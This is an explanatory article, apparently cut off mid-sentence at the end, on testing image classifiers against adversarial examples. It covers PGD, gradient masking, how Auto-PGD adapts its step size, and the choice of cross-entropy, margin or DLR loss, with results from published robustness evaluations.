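# Testing adversarial robustness with several attacks: what Auto-PGD, Square Attack and the rest of an ensemble each add

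## What a robustness test measures and how a gradient attack can mislead it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to cause an error. The subject grew out of the discovery that a neural network can misclassify a photograph, often with high confidence, after a change too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range. One network misread 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them easily.

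Many teams have proposed defences since. To test a defence, an evaluator attacks the defended model and counts the errors. A weak attack makes a fragile model look robust, so evaluators now often run several attacks that work in different ways.

### The threat model and the search for an error

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any error (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong label (a targeted attack). The capabilities are usually a limit, ε, on the size of the change. The l∞ measure limits the change to each pixel value, while l2 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common l∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255,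 or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change in each pixel affects the model's output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the results, which in a score-based attack are the model's scores for each class. Evaluators normally assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. This is also the more cautious assumption, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

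With the threat model fixed, an attack becomes an optimisation problem. Let g be a classifier that gives every class a score and picks the highest, and let x be an image that g correctly assigns to class c. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the attacker's task in this form:

maximise L(g(z), c) over z, subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε and z ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

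Here d(x, z) is the l∞ or l2 distance, and the last condition keeps pixel values valid. L is a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which most classifiers are trained to minimise. Any z that meets the conditions and that the model misclassifies is an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

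Random changes are a poor way to solve this problem, and a linear model shows why. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w, then a change η moves the score by the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. Under an l∞ limit of ε, that sum is largest when every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the score moves by about 96 times the average magnitude, even though no pixel changes visibly. Random noise of the same size leaves the score unchanged on average, because the effects of the individual changes cancel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy applied the idea to neural networks with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient of the loss in place of the weights and takes a single step.

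Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the multi-step version of that attack the standard one. It goes by the name projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss, and its update for an l∞ limit is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(g(xₜ), c) ) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value at the current image. The sign function keeps only the directions, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. As in the linear case, this uses the whole l∞ allowance. Under l2, the pixels share one allowance, so the attack instead rescales the gradient to a fixed length, keeping its proportions. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed set. For l∞, it clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.

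Evaluators usually run PGD from several random points in the allowed set, because the loss has many separate peaks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used fairly typical settings: 20 steps of 0.25ε each, with three restarts, taking the worst result for each image. The 20 steps add up to 5ε, enough to cross the allowed interval of width 2ε more than twice.

### Why the result is an upper bound

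If PGD finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the example. If PGD fails, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts the image as a success for the model in both cases, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the limit. A stronger attack can lower the bound towards the true value, but showing that the two are equal requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate, because even a long attack can miss an example.

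In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same argument in terms of loss. The true adversarial risk is the average, over the data, of the highest loss anywhere in the allowed set. An evaluation reports the average loss at the points that one attack reached, which can't be higher than the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. Ordinary test error is unbiased, so adding test images tends to bring it closer to the true value, but more images don't correct the underestimate from a weak attack. The true risk of a large network usually can't be computed, so they propose a more tractable question: if the model had adversarial examples, would this attack have found them?

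The gap can be a few percentage points or the whole reported accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on PGD examples (adversarial training), Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, which combines two forms of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, lowered it to 44.04%. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that uses a denoising network to remove suspected perturbations. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, its robust accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to 0% under a stronger attack, a failure that readers could not have predicted from the 75% figure alone.

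### Gradient masking

An attack that took too few steps can be fixed by running it longer. Gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby, is harder to fix. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that the gradients may be too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction, and illustrates the problem with a staircase function.

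Suppose that the input is a single number x, that the loss equals x, and that the model errs when the loss exceeds 0.6. The original input is 0.43, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.2. The slope is 1 everywhere, so PGD climbs to 0.63 and finds an error. Now suppose the model first rounds its input up to the next tenth. The loss at 0.43 becomes 0.5, and the slope is zero there and at almost every other point. PGD moves according to the sign of the slope, which is now zero, so it stays at 0.43 however many steps it has. Yet every input between 0.60 and 0.63 causes an error, with a loss of 0.7. A search that compared the losses at 0.43 and 0.55 would find a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and could move in that direction. Random restarts might land in the narrow range of errors by luck when the input is one number, but they are very unlikely to do so in 3,072 dimensions.

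A defence of this kind barely reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow's function is h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and c is the number of steps per unit. With c = 255, it reduces the model's input to the 8-bit precision of an ordinary digital image, yet its gradient is still zero almost everywhere.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on masked gradients. They circumvented six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model set in its own paper. They traced the masking to three causes.

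Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because some operation in the model has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding is one such operation. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000, and the row changes only when the value crosses a level. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues kept the true encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Accuracy dropped to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The original evaluation had already included a sign of the problem, because adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the supposedly stronger white-box attack had.

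Gradients are random when the model or its preprocessing changes from run to run. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. A gradient from one run applies only to that run's size and padding, and accuracy was still 32.8% under the developers' strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% with Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random transformations before each step.

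Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations because the derivative is a product of many factors. PixelDefend, which rebuilds the image with a generative model before classifying it, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the rebuilding step reduced this to 9%. Uesato and colleagues independently brought it below 10% as well.

| Defence at ICLR 2018 | Cause of masking | Data | Accuracy left by Athalye and colleagues |
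|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST (digits) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
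| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the data and the size of the allowed change differ, and some of these defences did better when combined with adversarial training. Still, both defences without masking were forms of adversarial training. In the 2020 paper *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they had selected, which failed for a wider range of reasons.

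Masking also appears in models that nobody designed to have it. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports misleading attack failures in many conventionally trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues found masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. They trained ten models on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, changing only the random seed, and seven showed signs of masking. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out masking just because the description of a defence includes no staircase.

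### Why a second gradient attack adds little

When a model is tested with several attacks, how much the attacks differ matters more than how many there are. Carlini and colleagues note that PGD and the Basic Iterative Method are nearly identical except for PGD's random start, and advise running one of them alongside a different kind of attack. A near-copy probably adds little even when the model's gradients are sound. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. A near-copy also adds little when the model's gradients are masked, because all such attacks take their direction from the same useless gradients.

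Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, deliberately created a staircase function by rounding CIFAR-10 inputs to six levels. PGD then succeeded on 13.5% of the images that the model had classified correctly, and a variant with momentum on 13.3%. Their own attack succeeded on 53.8%. It keeps a population of candidate changes and generates new ones from the best, so it depends less on any one gradient, though it also takes some gradient steps. On a robustly trained model without the rounding, the same three attacks succeeded on 39.6%, 38.7% and 40.5% of images, so the different search method had a large advantage only where the gradients had failed.

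On one model accidentally masked by TRADES training, Li and colleagues measured 28.72% robust accuracy with ten-step PGD. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, gave 19.24%, so using the gradient better helped. Auto-PGD with another loss gave 18.85%, and FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, gave 19.20%. The results of these three strong attacks were within half a point of one another, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that the model's robust accuracy was about 19%. But Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses only the model's scores, brought the figure down to 12.15%.

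Ten-step PGD also ranked the models in the wrong order. Under that attack, a second model with the same settings but no masking had only 24.41% accuracy, less than the masked model. Under the full AutoAttack ensemble, the unmasked model kept 20.27% and the masked one 10.42%. Square Attack alone would not have been a safe replacement, because it reduced the unmasked model's accuracy only to 24.26%, about three points higher than under the best gradient attack.

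## Removing the hand-tuned step size: how Auto-PGD works

On the masked model that Li and colleagues tested, accuracy was over nine points lower under Auto-PGD (APGD) than under ten-step PGD. The two attacks differ mainly in how far they move at each step. In ordinary PGD, the evaluator sets that distance by hand, and a poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed APGD so that the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

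### Three faults in ordinary PGD

Croce and Hein start with the fixed step size. With a fixed step, PGD may never reach a maximum, even on problems with no false peaks. Under an l∞ limit, every step has the same length, however close the peak is. Suppose the loss is highest when a single pixel value is 0.1ε above its original, and PGD uses the common step of 0.25ε. The attack moves from 0 past the peak to 0.25ε, returns to 0, and repeats this for as long as it runs.

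The same thing happens with real images. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on a robust CIFAR-10 model. One run began alternating between two images after 845 iterations, and another began cycling through four images after 934. PGD's next step depends only on the current image, so once it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same steps. Doldo and colleagues suggest that the attack often moves toward a peak just outside the allowed set and that the projection pulls it back to the boundary each time.

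A step can also be too short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD with a step of 0.01 was weaker than the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack it extends, on cybersecurity classifiers for tables of numerical data. PGD grew steadily stronger as the step increased, and was the stronger attack at 0.05 and above. The single step always reached the edge of the allowed set, but N steps of size α can move a value by at most Nα, which may fall short of the edge.

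The second fault is that PGD does not adapt to the number of iterations available. Its first 25 steps are the same whether it runs for 25 iterations or 1,000. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps did not give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

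PGD also keeps the same step size whether the loss has been rising steadily or has stopped rising.

### One iteration of APGD

APGD begins with large steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows. The first step size, η, is 2ε. Under an l∞ limit, this is the full width of the allowed interval, so after clipping, every pixel value with a nonzero gradient lands at one end of its range, wherever it started.

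After that first step, each iteration has two parts:

z = Π( xₖ + η · sign( ∇ₓ L(g(xₖ), c) ) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The first line takes an ordinary PGD step to a proposed point z. The second line combines three quarters of the proposed move with one quarter of the previous move, and the part from the previous move is called momentum. Under l2, the rescaled gradient replaces the sign of the gradient, as in PGD.

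Suppose ε = 8/255 and a pixel value was at its original level one iteration ago and is now 4 levels higher. The gradient now points downwards. A step of 16 levels would take the value to 12 levels below the original, and the projection clips this to −8. Plain PGD would make this full move from 4 to −8, a change of −12 levels. APGD instead moves the value to 4 + 0.75 × (−12) + 0.25 × 4 = −4. Of the 4-level difference between the two results, 3 levels come from taking only three quarters of the proposed move and 1 comes from the earlier upward move. Croce and Hein wanted this bias towards the previous direction because the early steps are so large.

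APGD then compares the new loss with the highest loss so far and saves the image if the new loss is higher. It does this because large steps often overshoot, so the latest image may have a much lower loss than an earlier one.

### When the step size changes

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint.
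2. APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not increased since then.

The second condition is needed to detect cycles that the first one misses, because the first only counts how often the loss rises from one iteration to the next. For example, a loss that repeatedly climbs from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and then falls back to 1.0 rises in three iterations out of four, so it can satisfy the 75% rule indefinitely without ever exceeding 1.3.

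Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the saved image with the highest loss, because shorter steps search a smaller area, which should be centered on the best point found so far. In the earlier example, PGD alternated between 0 and 0.25ε while the peak lay at 0.1ε. APGD would return to 0, the better of those two points. Leaving momentum aside, a halved step from there reaches 0.125ε, only 0.025ε from the peak.

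The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the budget. The first two fractions are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each period is thus shorter than the last by 3% of the budget, until it reaches a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the first period has 22 iterations and the second has 19, which puts the second checkpoint at 41. The full schedule is:

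| Checkpoint | Iterations since the last one | Rises needed to meet the 75% rule | Step size if APGD has halved it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

At iteration 22, the 75% rule requires the loss to have risen at least 17 times (0.75 × 22 = 16.5). If it rose fewer times, APGD halves the step from 2ε to ε and returns to the best image found so far. If it rose often enough and reached a new high, the step stays at 2ε until iteration 41.

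The long first period gives the attack time to explore. Later checks come more often, since short steps tend to raise the loss more frequently but by smaller amounts. With a budget of 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint moves to iteration 220, so a longer attack also explores for longer. As expected, Croce and Hein observed that with a larger budget the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

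APGD still has hand-picked constants, such as 0.75 and 0.22. Croce and Hein kept them the same for every model and dataset, so an evaluator has nothing to tune for a new defence, and a developer can't choose a weak setting.

### How much it gains over PGD

Croce and Hein first compared PGD with momentum and APGD over long runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry and colleagues and from the TRADES paper. They gave PGD 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and APGD budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations. PGD's loss levelled off at every step size. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

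They then tested 43 models from published defences against l∞ attacks: 31 for CIFAR-10, nine for MNIST, two for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Each version and APGD had five restarts of 100 iterations. They made the comparison with each of three losses: cross-entropy, a margin loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and the DLR loss, which is a rescaled form of that gap.

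| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The table shows the PGD version that most often gave the lowest accuracy of the six. The count of wins is a demanding test because APGD had to beat whichever version did best on each model. An evaluator would have to run all six, using six times the compute, to identify that version. On six other models trained against l2 attacks, APGD gave the lowest accuracy on four or five, depending on the loss.

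The average gains are modest, between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and the gain over a good step size on a well-behaved model is even smaller. With cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the best of the six PGD versions left 44.81% robust accuracy and APGD left 44.56%. PGD without momentum at a step of 2ε left 46.46%, so a bad choice would have overestimated robust accuracy by almost two points. The choice matters far more on some other models. One defence that combined several networks kept 7.27%, 5.96% or 17.23% accuracy under PGD without momentum, depending on the step size, and 3.53% under APGD. APGD is probably useful mostly for avoiding such bad choices, rather than for improving on an expert's best one.

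### Why a very large fixed step sometimes wins

With the margin and DLR losses, PGD beat APGD by more than a percentage point only on models where the extreme step of 2ε was the best of the three sizes. The same pattern appears with cross-entropy on feature scattering, a CIFAR-10 defence. PGD without momentum left 67.38% accuracy with a step of ε/10, 66.79% with ε/4 and 57.31% with 2ε, while APGD left 62.03%.

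Croce and Hein think these defences probably distort the loss so that following its gradient upward no longer leads to errors. PGD with a 2ε step then works as what they call an informed random search. Each step moves the pixel values to the ends of their ranges, so a run of 100 iterations can test many widely separated images, and the attack succeeds if any one of them is misclassified.

APGD starts with the same step size, but its momentum and halving rule probably make it weaker here. Momentum shortens the jumps, and adding it to the 2ε version of PGD raised the remaining accuracy from 57.31% to 61.15%, close to APGD's result. The halving rule may weaken the attack further. If the loss fluctuates erratically, it will rarely rise in 75% of the iterations, so APGD shortens its steps and searches locally using a misleading gradient.

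On most of the other models, a step of 2ε did significantly worse than the smaller ones, so this result is not a reason to use it everywhere. It also doesn't help at all where the gradient is exactly zero, as in Goodfellow's staircase. Even on feature scattering, 57.31% was far too high, since the full AutoAttack ensemble brought the figure down to 36.64%.

### APGD against other gradient attacks

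APGD remains in regular use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new kind of defence, describes it as a core part of AutoAttack. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it to produce the training examples for robust models, including under an l1 limit, which caps the sum of all pixel changes. Under this limit, APGD changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients, where each unit of change raises the loss most.

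The broadest comparison is *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step could therefore take 1,000 steps.

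The benchmark's measure, optimality, covers every size of change instead of a single ε. For each image, the benchmark finds the smallest change with which any of the attacks caused an error, and it uses these smallest changes to draw the lowest known curve of robust accuracy against ε. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches this one, and less the further its curve lies above it. APGD normally works at one chosen ε, so the benchmark runs it at ten sizes in turn, within the same total budget, to find the smallest that causes an error.

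Under l∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD ranked first with 97.6% and untargeted APGD second with 97.5%. Targeted APGD also ranked first on ImageNet, with 99.2%. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 92.9%, tying with DDN, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. None of the attacks that ranked first had a fixed step size. But the Basic Iterative Method, which is nearly identical to PGD, was close behind with 94.6% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it scored 98%, one point more than untargeted APGD.

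Differences between implementations of the same attack were often much larger than that:

- **Restarts.** The original APGD code for l1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which exhausted the budget before the attack had tried the smaller changes. This penalty depends partly on the benchmark's budget, since extra restarts can only help an evaluator who tests one ε and has computing time to spare.
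- **Default loss.** On ImageNet under l∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss.
- **Batches.** With CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, the l∞ version of APGD in the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass and never computed a gradient. On one robust model it still had a recorded success rate of 10.1%, which can only have come from images that the model already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues fed it one image at a time, it performed as well as the best versions.

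An evaluator who ran that last version in batches would have reported the model's ordinary accuracy as its robust accuracy. Cinà and colleagues also found errors that made other attacks crash. Pintor and colleagues showed in 2022 that some implementations return the last image of a run even when an earlier one was better, so AttackBench itself keeps the best image from each run.

Counting iterations doesn't make a comparison fair either, because an attack can appear stronger simply by using the model more often. Some implementations of FAB compute two gradients per iteration where one would do, and other attacks restart or tune their own settings internally. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of this work, advises evaluators to audit an attack's code before trusting its results.

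### Changing the direction, or keeping the step fixed

Some later work keeps APGD's step rule and changes the direction of travel. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, replace the gradient with

sₖ = ∇ₓ L(g(xₖ), c) + βₖ · sₖ₋₁

where sₖ₋₁ is the previous direction. The weight βₖ depends on how the gradient has changed since the last iteration, so the influence of the past varies, whereas APGD's momentum always has the same weight. The method comes from the solution of linear equations, and it helps where the steepest direction is a poor guide to the peak. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), also drops the momentum term.

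Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 robust models under l∞, using the margin loss and five restarts of 100 iterations for each attack. ACG succeeded on more images for 63 of the models. On about three quarters of the models, one run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD, and the two attacks took about the same time per run. APGD's success rate rose quickly and then nearly levelled off, while ACG was still finding new errors at the end. ACG moved further between iterations and switched more often between wrong classes, which fits its developers' explanation that it searches more widely. The gains in success rate were small. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, ACG's rate ranged from 0.21 points below APGD's to 1.01 points above it.

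Doldo and colleagues instead kept PGD's fixed step size and stopped the attack as soon as an image recurred, because it could then find nothing new. This cut the number of iterations by about 90% or more on eight of twelve robust models without changing the measured accuracy. On two CIFAR-100 models, where images rarely recurred, it saved less than 2% of iterations.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that Croce and Hein's comparison was not completely fair, because PGD could have used the iterations it wasted in cycles for extra restarts. The objection is reasonable, but the effect is small. When they added those restarts on seven CIFAR models, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points. That is about the size of APGD's advantage on the model of Mądry and colleagues, but far less than its advantage on the harder defences.

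Doldo and colleagues' stronger claim is that plain PGD is often the better attack. On three of the seven models the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and APGD was stronger on two of these. On the other four, accuracy was 7 to 12 points lower under PGD than under APGD. At least one of these large gaps is doubtful. For a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, Doldo and colleagues measured 69.35% accuracy under APGD, whereas Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% with the same ε, loss and budget. The two teams' results for fixed-step PGD on that model agree to within 0.2 points, so the discrepancy probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD. Given what AttackBench found, an evaluator who sees APGD trail fixed-step PGD by seven points on such a model should check the code and settings first.

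## Choosing what the attack maximises: cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses

APGD sets its own step size, but the evaluator still chooses the loss it maximises. Cross-entropy, the most common choice, can have a gradient of exactly zero even on a model that is easy to fool. No step-size rule can correct that, so evaluators need to choose the loss as carefully as the optimiser.

### How the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero

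Suppose a classifier gives an image the scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, one for each class, and class 1 is correct. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Cross-entropy (CE) is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability:

CE = −log p₁ = −s₁ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

To get the gradient, differentiate the two terms with respect to the pixels. The first gives −∇s₁. The second gives the sum of exp(sᵢ)∇sᵢ divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the sum of pᵢ∇sᵢ. Together they make

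∇CE = (p₁ − 1)∇s₁ + p₂∇s₂ + p₃∇s₃ + …

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals the sum of pᵢ(∇sᵢ − ∇s₁) over the wrong classes. Each term is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the correct one, weighted by that wrong class's probability.

If the model is very confident, all these weights are tiny. This would not matter in exact arithmetic, because PGD's steps don't depend on the size of the gradient. But in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or roughly e⁻¹⁰³, and anything much smaller becomes zero.

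Take the scores (120, 5, 0). Software normally subtracts the highest score from all three before taking exponentials, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponentials are then 1, e⁻¹¹⁵ and e⁻¹²⁰. The second is about 10⁻⁵⁰, small enough that it and the third are rounded to zero. The probabilities are then exactly 1, 0 and 0, and all three weights in the gradient are zero, so PGD and APGD have no direction to follow and stay where they are.

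Dividing every score by 100 gives (1.2, 0.05, 0). The order of the scores is the same, so the model makes the same decision on this image and every other. The exponentials are now 1, 0.317 and 0.301, and the probabilities are 0.618, 0.196 and 0.186. The weights on the three score gradients are −0.382, 0.196 and 0.186, so the attack can proceed.

Part of the gradient disappears much earlier, once the correct class leads by about 17 and single precision rounds p₁ to 1. The weight on ∇s₁ is then zero, while the wrong classes still have tiny positive weights, so the attack raises the wrong scores but no longer lowers the correct one. Double precision (64 bits) raises the lead at which the whole gradient vanishes from about 103 to about 744. A developer can still scale the scores past that limit, because multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change any predictions. Croce and Hein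 had already reported in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that PGD can fail catastrophically when the scores have the wrong scale.

### The margin and DLR losses

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2017, avoids exponentials:

Margin loss = highest wrong score − s₁

This loss is the negative of the margin, so it is positive exactly when the model makes an error. (Square Attack also uses the margin, though it computes no gradients.) If class 2 is the strongest wrong class, the gradient is ∇s₂ − ∇s₁, and the weights on the two terms stay the same size however confident the model is. Rescaling the scores multiplies the gradient by a constant but does not change its direction. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle, because the numbers could become too small to store.

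Their own proposal, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, removes the scale altogether:

DLR = −(s₁ − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the DLR loss, a constant that multiplies every score cancels between the numerator and the denominator, and a constant added to every score drops out of the differences. For an image the model classifies correctly, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

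| Loss | Value at (120, 5, 0) | Value at (1.2, 0.05, 0) | Effect of rescaling on the attack's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0, with zero gradient | 0.48 | Changes it, and can erase it |
| Margin | −115 | −1.15 | None, except in extreme cases |
| DLR | −0.96 | −0.96 | None |

The denominator also affects where the attack goes. Suppose the scores are (10, 6, 2), with the correct class first. An attack on the margin loss could halve them all to (5, 3, 1), which reduces the margin from 4 to 2 but leaves their proportions unchanged. The DLR loss is −0.5 in both cases, so an attack that maximises it gains nothing from this rescaling. Changing the original scores to (10, 9, 2) raises the DLR loss to −0.125, but raising the third score as well, to (10, 9, 9), lowers it to −1. The DLR loss therefore favours points where one wrong class has almost caught up with the correct class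 and the rest are well behind. Croce and Hein wanted this bias towards a changed decision.

Far from the decision boundary, the same denominator can be a drawback. At (120, 5, 0), the DLR gradient is proportional to

∇s₂ − 0.96∇s₃ − 0.04∇s₁

Most of the step goes into separating the two wrong classes and very little into lowering the correct one, which may be one reason why an untargeted DLR attack sometimes does worse than a margin attack on a confident model. At logits (10, 9, 2), by contrast, the weights on ∇s₃ and ∇s₁ are −0.125 and −0.875, so the direction is close to that of the margin loss.

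In Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 l∞ models, attacks using the margin loss left a model's accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR, and at most five points lower. DLR is therefore the less risky choice for an evaluator who can use only one of the two losses in an untargeted attack.

### The same model at different scales

Croce and Hein demonstrated the scaling problem on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), which has 81.30% accuracy on ordinary images. They divided its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change its decisions, and attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy, using 1,000 test images. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the scores made the same attack far more effective.

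On the full test set, without rescaling, APGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the targeted form of DLR. A better step size could not have closed this gap. With cross-entropy, APGD and the six PGD versions in Croce and Hein's comparison all left 78.94% accuracy, because they had the same useless gradient.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a fix that keeps cross-entropy but rescales the scores. Before each step, the attack divides the scores by the current gap between the two highest, so the top two always differ by 1 when they enter the loss. It treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. After 100 iterations on the model of Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.12% with plain cross-entropy, 40.15% with the rescaled version, 40.07% with the margin loss and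 45.10% with untargeted DLR. Rescaling therefore made cross-entropy about as effective as the margin loss on this model.

Yu and colleagues also derived a version that recalculates the best scale at every iteration to minimise the relative rounding error. It reduced accuracy further than plain cross-entropy on 29 of 30 models. They attribute this consistent advantage to floating-point error, which is probably only part of the explanation. On every model except that of Atzmon and colleagues, the gain was below four points and plain cross-entropy already worked reasonably well. Rescaling also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes, which would alter the attack's direction even in exact arithmetic.

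### Attacking one wrong class at a time

An evaluator who wants to find any error can still use targeted attacks, by running one for each wrong class and counting a success if any of them works. For a target class t, the DLR loss becomes

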